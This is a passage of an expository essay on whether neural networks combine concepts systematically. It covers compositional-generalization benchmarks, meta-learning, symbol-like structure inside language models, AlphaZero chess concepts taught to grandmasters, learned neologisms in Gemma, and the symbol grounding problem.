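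Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that JOHN is not really a part of such a matrix. The word "John" is on the page whenever the written sentence is, so it can have effects, but our last matrix contains only the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1. Fodor criticized Smolensky's solution again in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work* (1997). The objection seems weak, because the next layer of a network can do the multiplication that recovers JOHN, and JOHN can then have effects.

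Fodor and McLaughlin also made a harder demand, that a theory of the mind should imply that minds are systematic. Showing that a network can be systematic is not enough to meet it. Hadley explains that they appealed to a principle of "nomological necessity", which concerns what must happen given the laws that govern a system. He doubted that any network then in existence would pass this test. A system would not pass just by using symbols, either, since a programmer could write a symbol system with a rule for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". A system is systematic if it has general rules instead of a list of special cases, and whether a network has them depends on what it learns.

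### A verb that the network has met only by itself

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks combine concepts by structure, using SCAN, a benchmark of simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out. A network has to translate "walk twice" into WALK WALK, and "jump around right twice and walk thrice" into a much longer list of actions. In the best-known version, the training examples use the other verbs in many kinds of commands but give "jump" only by itself. The test uses combinations such as "jump twice". Networks learned the training commands almost perfectly but failed badly on these combinations.

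Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen built a similar benchmark, COGS, from English sentences in 2020. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical formula. A word that is always the subject in training, such as "hedgehog", may be the object in the test. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), transformers got 96 to 99 per cent right on new sentences of the kinds they had seen in training, but only 16 to 35 per cent on other kinds.

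Some versions of these benchmarks are less demanding. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) suggests that the version of SCAN that splits commands randomly between training and test measures only weak systematicity, the ability to handle new sentences in which the words occupy familiar positions. Even when Lake and Baroni withheld 98 per cent of the training commands, every test command without a conjunction had also occurred in training, eight times on average. By contrast, the "jump" test requires a network to handle a word in positions where it never appeared in training.

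It may also be slightly unfair. In the training set, all the other verbs combine freely and "jump" never does, so a network that begins with no knowledge of language has little evidence that "jump" can combine too. People who meet a new verb, by contrast, have already learned thousands of others.

### Practice at learning new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) gave a network this sort of experience. They trained an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable weights on 100,000 episodes. Each episode had its own randomly generated grammar, some worked examples and some questions. Because the words changed meaning from one episode to the next, the network had to learn how to work out meanings from the examples rather than remember them. This is why researchers call the method meta-learning, or learning to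 learn. The network's weights stayed fixed during the test.

Lake and Baroni gave people and the network the same made-up language. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" tripled whatever came before it, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. Together, these rules made "wif blicket dax kiki lug" mean blue, green, red, green.

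After studying 14 examples, 25 people answered ten new questions and got 80.7 per cent right. The network got 82.4 per cent right when it chose answers at random in proportion to the probabilities it gave them. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5 per cent right and the network 77.8 per cent. When the network always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right in its most systematic run.

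Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make human-like mistakes about as often as people did, so the close match between 80.7 and 82.4 is less impressive than it looks. The perfect score and the results on the older benchmarks are more informative. For the benchmarks, they only kept swapping the meanings of words during training and did not have the network imitate people. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

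| Test | Plain transformer | With meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, familiar kinds of command | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, new uses of words | 6.08 | 0.87 |

The plain transformer did far better on COGS than the 2020 models, even allowing for the three kinds of question that the last row leaves out. Some of the early failures were therefore probably due to details of training, not to a limit on what networks can do. But the network trained by meta-learning got every answer wrong on those three kinds of question, which involve new sentence structures, and on SCAN commands that require longer answers than any in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works only if the new task as a whole resembles the tasks the network has practised.

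Woydt and colleagues suspect that even the successes depend heavily on memory. They found that 179 of 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had kept out of training used a combination of rules that had occurred in training, if one ignores which words and colours stood for what. They also had Lake and Baroni's network answer every question in these episodes ten times. In its three worst episodes, it was right only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time.

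In the worst episode, one word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice". The only example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", and the network kept tripling things it should have doubled. Woydt and colleagues argue that a systematic reasoner would at least have suspected that the two words had different meanings. In another episode, the network grouped the words of similar instructions inconsistently.

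The overlap between episodes doesn't undermine the comparison with people, because Lake and Baroni excluded that test's grammar from training, including versions with the words and colours exchanged. The three worst episodes out of 200 are also weak evidence about typical performance. Still, a network with a general ability to infer rules should not do so poorly on "twice". People might also get the same confusing example wrong, and testing them on it would be the natural next step.

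### Results from 2025 and 2026

By 2025, several methods had enabled networks to score perfectly or nearly perfectly on SCAN and COGS. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), these methods either add artificial training examples or drastically change the network's design in ways that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks. Meta-learning gets networks past 70 per cent on the hardest versions.

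A more promising idea is to train for structure directly. In one sense, a network has structure if we can calculate its representation of a phrase from its representations of the parts. The 2026 paper on representational homomorphism measures how far a network falls short of this. Transformers with a smaller error handle new combinations better, and training them to reduce the error improves their performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) instead compares learning from correct answers with reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers and gets a score for them. For questions about geography, the score can depend on whether an answer contains the right parts and follows the right template. The study also uses SCAN, COGS and CFQ, a benchmark whose hardest versions make the combinations of familiar parts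 in the test as different as possible from those in training.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also provides independent support for meta-learning. In that study, a network that had practised on many tasks did well on combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it learned the rules better when similar examples came in blocks than when they were mixed up.

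Most of these networks are small and learn only the benchmark. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, find the evidence much stronger for large language models. These can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem, a combination they are unlikely to have seen. About 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they still sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, a mistake we would expect from a system that added up concepts without binding them.

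### Learning the parts first

If learners build new concepts from known ones, it should help to teach a network some basic concepts and then have it combine them. DeepMind tried this in 2017 with a program also named SCAN (Symbol-Concept Association Network). *Imagine this* (Lerchner, Higgins and Botvinick, 2017) compares the program to a baby in a cot, since it could turn its head but not move around. In a simulated room, it saw a hat, a suitcase or an ice lolly against different backgrounds. Without any labels, it learned to represent each scene by properties such as the type of object and the colours of the object, wall and floor.

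The program then learned words from as few as five labelled pictures per concept. To learn "suitcase", it had to learn that the word depended on the type of object, not the colour of the wall. It also learned the operators "and", "ignore" and "in common" from examples. The researchers could then define a new word, "woog", as a green object in a yellow room with a pink floor. The program had never been shown a woog, but it drew pictures that fitted the description.

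This was an early machine version of learning about yuzus from a sentence, but only in a tiny world. The definition of "woog" is only a list of properties, with fixed places for the object, wall and floor. The order of the list doesn't matter, just as C ⊔ D is the same as D ⊔ C, so the program did not have to solve the problem of John and Mary.

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, tested more directly whether it helps to learn the parts first. They trained two networks to play a game in which one, the sender, describes some pictures and the other, the receiver, picks them out. The networks had to develop their own vocabulary, a codebook in which each vector served as a word. In the first step, the sender saw at least two pictures that shared a single concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and averaged its vectors for them.

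The sender can learn more from two pictures than from one. Suppose the three numbers in a vector stand for blue, circle and square. The blue circle is (1, 1, 0) and the blue square is (1, 0, 1), so their average is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Blue stays at 1, while circle and square are each at 0.5. With only the blue circle, the sender could not tell whether the word should stand for the colour, the shape or both.

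In the second step, the sender had to describe a picture by combining words from the codebook. The test phrases had not occurred in training. If "red square" was in the test, for example, the networks had been trained on RED and SQUARE but never on a description that required both. The datasets included pairs of handwritten digits (70 combinations for training and 15 for testing), artificial objects with five properties each (25,024 for training and 958 for testing), and photographs of everyday scenes. The method reached perfect accuracy on several datasets, and in some cases the networks could describe new combinations without any training in the second step.

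These results support the idea that learning basic concepts separately makes it easier to combine them. But Carmeli and colleagues chose which concepts the pictures would share, which gave the networks a lot of help in finding the right parts. The sender's messages were also unordered sets of words, and their length had to match the number of concepts in the phrase. Such a message could mention a dog and a man, but not which one had bitten the other.

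### Looking for roles inside a language model

Most networks that handle sentences well never had separate lessons in the parts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated whether they nevertheless arrive at something like tensor products. Smolensky himself is one of the researchers. They fit an equation of his type to a network's vectors, replace the vectors with the equation's output, and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers. The equation is

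W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a vector for an item, such as a word, and each r is a vector for its role. W and b allow for the fact that a network may stretch, turn or shift the whole arrangement.

The first tests used small networks that reversed lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The roles were the letters' positions, counted from both ends. With the equation in place, all ten copies of one network still got at least 99.98 per cent of the lists right. An equation that gave every letter the same role, and so only added up the letters, did badly on this task. It worked well for networks that had learned to put letters in alphabetical order, where their original order doesn't matter. The networks therefore seem to represent order when the task requires it.

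The researchers then studied GPT-OSS, an openly available OpenAI language model with about 20 billion adjustable numbers. Its tasks included arithmetic, logic, short computer programs and changes to the grammar of sentences. The best equations used roles suited to the task, such as "adjective that describes the object". When these equations replaced all of the model's vectors for the parts of the input that varied, accuracy fell by no more than 2.36 percentage points on any task.

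This kind of equation also lets us edit a thought. To turn "John loves Mary" into "John loves Bill", we subtract MARY as loved from the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), and add BILL as loved. If BILL is (2, 5), the result has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 5). McCoy and colleagues made similar changes inside GPT-OSS. Replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. They could also move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", so that the model continued as if the economists were polite instead of the tourists. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3 per cent.

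The network might still store JOHN AS LOVER and JOHN AS LOVED as two unconnected items. To test this, the researchers withheld some pairs, such as the letter C in third place, when they fitted the equation. If the network stored every pair separately, the equation could predict the missing ones no better than chance. With three pairs missing, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to match the three letters to the three places, so a random match would be right one time in six. The equation did much better than this for almost every network, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

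This is the strongest evidence so far that language models bind concepts to roles and use the result. However, it covers only simple, artificial inputs for which the researchers could guess the roles in advance, and it does not show how the model calculates the vectors. It also doesn't show what the model would do with a new combination, because the researchers withheld pairs only from the equation, and GPT-OSS's training data already included ordinary nouns in every role.

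McCoy and colleagues use the analogy between kings and queens to explain why a network with well-structured representations can still fail the "hedgehog" test. Suppose a program has learned vectors for many pairs of male and female words, but "queen" never occurred in its training text. The vectors for the other words may be regular, but the program has no sensible vector for "queen", because no training example has shaped it. A network might likewise develop a regular pattern for the combinations in its training data and not extend it to new ones.

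### Behaviour, mechanism and guarantee

The papers that find symbol-like structure conflict less with the critics than their titles suggest. Among the critics, Woydt and colleagues consider symbolic representations inside a network essential and want researchers to look for them. McCoy and colleagues found something close to such representations, though in other networks. The remaining dispute about the mechanism is whether approximate symbols are enough. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that networks come close to symbol systems without quite becoming them.

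One of their results fits this view well. They trained a separate program to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the final full stop. The program reconstructed 71 per cent of complicated sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's own vectors, and 96 per cent from the equation's versions of those vectors, though it had never trained on the equation's versions. The model's vectors apparently follow a regular pattern with some noise, and the equation removes the noise.

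Networks may escape McLaughlin's dilemma if they are systematic because they approximate symbols, since they would then explain systematicity without exactly implementing a classical language of thought. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, defends a related position about brains. He argues that neuroscience rules out a language of thought that works like the code of a digital computer, but supports language-like representations that ordinary neural processes handle differently.

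The disagreement about behaviour is mainly about standards. Griffiths and colleagues compare networks with people, who also make mistakes. Knowledge of the world distorts both people's and language models' judgements of whether an argument is valid. Woydt and colleagues expect a systematic learner to avoid unsystematic errors consistently, a standard people would probably not meet. Even people's score of 80.7 per cent in Lake and Baroni's experiment excludes five of the 30 recruits, who failed attention checks, and 13 per cent of the remaining data, which came from people who had not mastered the examples.

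The human standard seems right for judging whether networks combine concepts as people do. By that standard, large language models do well with ordinary sentences but are less convincing when the wording is odd. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that misspellings or unusual capitalization can change how a model responds to a dangerous request.

No network has met Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a guarantee of systematicity. The same type of transformer fails the "jump" test after ordinary training and passes it after meta-learning, so its design alone does not make it systematic. More data may not be enough either. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, notes that models still struggle after training on more language than a person would hear in 200 lifetimes.

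But perhaps nothing guarantees that people are systematic either. Children get better at learning words as they grow up, and Lake and Baroni suggest that practice may also improve their ability to combine words. If so, learning could explain why adults are systematic, even if the basic design of the brain does not ensure it. We would then expect people to be less systematic where they have had little practice. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory gives no reason to expect this, so experiments with young children could help decide between the two explanations.

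## Machine concepts that people have no word for

A network that combines concepts well may still be combining concepts that people do not have. The lack of a word for a concept does not prove that people lack the concept, since English has no single word for BLACK CAT and borrowed one for SCHADENFREUDE. People could define some wordless concepts by combining ones they already know. They might be able to learn others only from examples, as we learn the scent of a yuzu by smelling one. There could also be concepts that nobody can learn either way.

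### Whether the same task leads to the same concepts

Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a reason why machines might form concepts like ours, despite the common worry that artificial intelligence may understand the world in an alien way. For a given task and kind of data, there may be one best way to organise the data, which any good learner would tend to find. People and machines would then arrive at similar concepts even if they learned by very different mechanisms. Sotala also suggests that engineers could encourage this similarity by training a classifier to recognise concepts from human brain activity, and then requiring a machine's internal activity to be similar enough for the same classifier to work on it.

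In the discussion under the post, Sotala added that the argument needs two more assumptions. The first is that the same organisation is best for living cells and for digital computers, which he thought was probably not literally true. The second is that the human brain has come close to that organisation. He found this more plausible for old skills, such as combining sight with touch, than for recent ones, such as abstract mathematics. Experiments show that people combine sight with touch nearly as well as is statistically possible.

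Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong user, was more confident. He argued that the closer learners come to the best solution, the less they can differ. His example was vision, where the first stage of the visual cortex and the first layer of a trained image network both come to detect edges at particular angles. But edges are useful for almost any visual task, and other concepts may depend more on what the learner is trying to do. Another commenter asked whether we know what the brain is optimising. If people and machines have different goals, each goal could have its own best set of concepts.

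### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

Chess is a good test because people and programs play by the same rules and with the same goal. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts in it were not copied from people, as they could be in a language model that learns from text people wrote. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an expected result for the game, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations.

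McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for human chess concepts. Programmers had already turned many into formulas for Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested the probes on other positions. The probes could read many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. They generally did much worse on the raw board or on an untrained network, so training must have made the concepts easier to read.

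The researchers also tried to predict the network's expected result from the number of pieces on each side. The weights in their formula settled close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. King safety and piece mobility became important later in training. This is good evidence for Sotala's hypothesis, since AlphaZero had no human games to copy.

AlphaZero's versions of these concepts differ somewhat from the human ones. A probe for Stockfish's overall score gave a figure far too favourable to White in 12 positions, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's formula does not need to allow for such captures because another part of the program looks ahead. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network has to do some looking ahead itself, so its nearest equivalent of the score contains more information.

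Separate training runs also differed. After the same three opening moves by White, two runs chose one reply about 90 per cent of the time, while two others chose a different reply almost as often. Many players now consider the two replies equally good. When a task has several equally good solutions, learners can do it well in different ways, although a preferred move is not itself a concept.

This kind of search can find only concepts already on the list. Probe accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 main layers, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something not on the list. McGrath and colleagues broke the later layers' activity into recurring patterns without using labels, but they could not explain most of the patterns.

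### Looking for ideas beyond human play

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts missing from human play. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player or program can pass on to another to help it solve a task. They assumed that each concept is a direction in the network's activity, so they could have missed any that take the form of a curve.

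Like a sparse autoencoder, their method needs no human labels. Instead it uses AlphaZero's own choices. When the program searches, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. If it is following a plan, some property should be stronger along the chosen line, or weaker if the plan is to avoid something. For the first case, the researchers looked for a direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

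at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity on the chosen line and z⁻ is its activity on a rejected one. They also kept |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, which favours directions that involve few units. Suppose a layer has three units. At the first step its activity is (4, 1, 3) on the chosen line and (1, 3, 2) on the rejected one, and at the second step it is (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 4). Only the first unit is higher on the chosen line both times, so the direction (1, 0, 0) fits.

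A direction found like this could fit only one position by chance, or represent an idea that every club player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. To test whether each concept could be taught, they then found more positions that fitted it and took an earlier version of the network that chose the finished program's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they report, networks trained this way improved more than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teaching test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

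To measure novelty, they ran 17,184 positions from human games through the network, and as many from AlphaZero's own games. In one late layer, the activity varied in 7,857 independent dimensions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, although AlphaZero's positions were no more varied as inputs. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the same number of patterns in each set. If h₁ to hₖ are patterns from human games and a₁ to aₖ are patterns from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

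min |v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)|² − min |v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)|²,

where the β's and γ's are whatever amounts give the best fit. Suppose that v is (1, 2, 3), that the human patterns cover only the first two dimensions, and that AlphaZero's cover only the last two. The best human version is (1, 2, 0), with an error of 3² = 9. AlphaZero's is (0, 2, 3), with an error of 1, so the score is 8. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

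The error of 9 is like the yuzu's distance from the map of known fruit, because it comes from a dimension that the known patterns lack. But a positive score shows only that AlphaZero's patterns fit the concept better than the human patterns do, and the human patterns may still fit it. The human patterns are also AlphaZero's responses to human games, so they don't directly show ideas that players understand but rarely get to use.

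### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw how AlphaZero would have continued from the same positions, without a name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

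| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the number of correct answers rose from 13 to 24, or from a quarter to almost half. Of the 13 concepts, the players did better on 8, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If the lessons had no effect and a rise was as likely as a fall, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises between 5 and 6 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with that average and that mix of rises and falls must have a standard error of at least 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

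The main weakness is that the test with grandmasters had no comparison group. The student networks had one, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. The players may have improved because the first round taught them to expect strange moves, though Schut and colleagues think players this strong look for such moves anyway. Kramnik had also co-written the study by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well.

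One of the concepts can be related to familiar chess ideas. In one puzzle, the natural move is to bring a bishop to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the defences of Black's king, then retreats it to that square. In one continuation, the weakness allows White to give up the queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan, which a grandmaster described as "not natural", includes pushing a pawn that was helping to shelter its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

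The researchers describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains, often by improving the position of one's own pieces, but they doubt that this captures it fully. They also found statistical links with the human concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. Strong players already know each of these ideas, and what's new seems to be knowing when to combine them. A full definition in known terms may therefore exist, but the current one would not help anyone find the right move. This work is the best evidence so far for machine concepts that people can learn from examples. To show that people can learn them only from examples, someone would have to try teaching the same concepts to other players in words.

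### A new word for a language model

With a language model, researchers can also give the concept a word and ask the model what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They froze the model's existing weights and embeddings and added one embedding for the new word. Each training example was an ordinary question followed by a request for the kind of answer the new word named. It came with one response that showed the concept and one that did not. Training adjusted the new embedding to make the first response more likely and the second less likely. For each of seven simple concepts, they used 700 questions with three sets of responses to each.

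They scored a word by how far it moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

(result − normal) / (examples − normal).

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for the concept "single-sentence answer" averaged 1.2. The new word scored 98 per cent, which means Gemma's answers with it averaged about two sentences.

The researchers then asked Gemma to describe the new words, although it had never seen a description of any of them. To check a description, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured the effect in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The table gives the scores as percentages. A score above 100 means the model went further than the examples.

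| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentences | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

The long descriptions generally worked well, but Gemma did not write them alone. It answered a questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into an instruction. Gemini could have used the style of those answers as well as their content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", which may have been more common in Gemma's answers. Part of the success may therefore be due to Gemini's reading of the answers rather than to Gemma's knowledge of its own concepts.

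Individual synonyms did much worse. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's embedding, and some of the synonyms probably reflect that original word. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". It had apparently kept its old meaning when Gemma listed synonyms, though it now affected the model's answers in a new way.

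In an informal early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and one of the results was "lack". They took this for a mistake until they tried asking for "a lack answer", which cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, or 65 per cent of the way to the length of the examples. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe in this way, Gemma's answer listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by an instruction to repeat. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

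Brevity is an ordinary concept, even if "lack" is a strange label for it. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone. The new word may therefore reflect something in the examples that the researchers' own label did not cover. The phrase "a terse single sentence" covers most of what was missing, so this is a modest example of a machine concept that people can define in known terms after some investigation.

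People had chosen all seven concepts and could describe them. This made it possible to check the method, but it leaves open whether the method would work for a concept that nobody knew about. According to the summary, existing human languages will not be enough to describe what models learn, and no one yet knows under what conditions a model can describe it for us.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. The definition is short and easy to understand, but the concept is very hard to use, because the definition would not help a person write such an answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, but only 28 per cent of the time with five examples in its instructions instead.

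### What a language model can put into words

Asking a model about a concept works only if the model can express the relevant activity in words. People can describe only some of what happens in their brains. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that people can describe a plan to go shopping but adjust their posture without noticing. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar division in language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

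Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activity in one layer would affect the words that the model produces, either immediately or later in the text. They average these effects over 1,000 texts. If J is the average effect on the last layer, and W is the matrix that turns the last layer into a score for each word, the scores for an activity pattern h are

W J h,

apart from some rescaling. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from an effect that depends on the context. Suppose that one change raises the score for "bug" by 3, 2 and 4 in three texts, while another raises the score for "Paris" by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two. The first has an average effect of 3 and the second has none, so the lens would connect only the first change with its word.

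When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which were not in the question or the answer. It also showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified a protein's function from its sequence. Only a small number of these word-like representations were strongly active at a time, and most of the model's features were not part of them. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning.

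Some of the activity in a language model that the lens leaves out tracks routine properties that people already have concepts for, such as a word's part of speech or the length of a line of text. We therefore shouldn't conclude that most of what happens in the model is alien to us. A model may be unable to report something that we can describe easily once we have found it with a probe.

The lens is also poorly suited to concepts that people have no word for. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues mention extensions to phrases, but a concept with no name in any language would still not appear as one item. It might appear as an odd mixture of words or not at all.

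### Concepts that people might never acquire

The AlphaZero study includes one weak candidate for a concept that people cannot learn, which is playing for space while behind in material. In the 2023 version of the paper, Schut and colleagues describe a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but chose a different move in a new puzzle afterwards. The player rejected a pawn advance because Black could try to hold on to the extra material, while AlphaZero judged that Black's rook would then be badly placed. They conclude that the player had not learned the concept, which might be inherently difficult or might just need more examples.

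Their method could not have shown how common such concepts are, because people saw only candidates that had passed the test with a student network. Some of the rejected directions were probably meaningless, but others may have represented real concepts that are hard to teach.

Some of AlphaZero's plans may also depend on more calculation than a person can do. A player could understand the idea behind a sacrifice and still be unable to tell when it works. We might say such a player has the concept but cannot apply it reliably. Similarly, most of us know what a prime number is but could not say whether 1,000,003 is prime without a long calculation.

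People could in principle define every concept in a network, because the network is a calculation. For any direction in AlphaZero's activity, we could write out the calculation that produces it, using only the network's weights, multiplication, addition and max(0, z). But that definition would contain millions of numbers, and nobody could use it to recognise a good chess move. In practice, then, a concept is beyond people if it has no definition short enough to use and they cannot learn it from a manageable number of examples.

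A concept that people can't manage at first may become manageable later. Children take months to learn "two" and "three", and scientists took generations to develop the concept of temperature. The grandmasters had only four examples of each concept and limited time. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, to find out why their plans fail. If strong players still made no progress after years of such practice, we would have much better evidence that people can't learn the concept.

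## Whether relations among concepts settle what they are about

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's plans already knew what a bishop was, and the listener who heard about yuzus already knew mandarins. Comparison helped them because the familiar concepts were already about something. But if every concept gets its meaning from comparison with others, the familiar ones must too, and so must the ones they are compared with. Either something else connects the whole set of concepts to the world, or the relations among them are enough to settle what they are about.

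### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one string of shapes would only lead to other strings of shapes. Harnad pointed out that people who deciphered dead languages from texts alone already had a first language and knew the sort of things people write about.

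In a later post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) gives a simple test of whether a word is directly grounded. "Apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle apples. Most words don't need direct grounding, because people can learn them from definitions. He takes the dictionary studies, which he co-wrote, to show that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough. A correspondent had objected that blind people know a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. Harnad replies that blind people understand these descriptions through their own experience of other things, and that a program with only text has no such experience to draw on.

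In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models with a story about an octopus. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt this, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version the castaways might never notice the change, but the octopus still has no connection with coconuts except through the signals.

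### What structure leaves open

A large enough set of relations might fit only one part of the world. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our own experience. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that we would then know little more about it than how many things there are.

Suppose that the village of Ash is higher than Birch and Cray, and that Birch is higher than Cray. Now take a teaspoon, the Moon and last Tuesday. In logic a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so we can define one that holds between the teaspoon and the Moon, between the teaspoon and last Tuesday, and between the Moon and last Tuesday. It has the same structure as "higher than" has among the villages. The trick always works. If R is the original relation and f pairs the old things with the new ones, we define R′ so that

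R′(f(x), f(y)) holds exactly when R(x, y) does.

To say that some relation with this structure exists among three things is therefore only to say that there are three things.

The natural reply is that the relation must be a real one, such as height or distance, rather than an arbitrary list of pairs. This seems right, but anyone who says which relation they mean is giving information beyond structure.

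Even with a real relation, the structure may leave open which thing is which. Suppose three trees stand in an orchard, each 4 metres from the other two, and we have a plan of the orchard with three dots at equal distances. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to pair the dots with the trees, and all of them are consistent with the distances. If someone tells us which dot is the pear tree, two ways remain, and a second label leaves only one.

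If the distances are 3, 4 and 5 metres instead, we don't need labels. If the pear tree stands where the 3-metre and 5-metre sides meet, for example, only one dot on the plan is in the corresponding position. Any other pairing would get at least two distances wrong.

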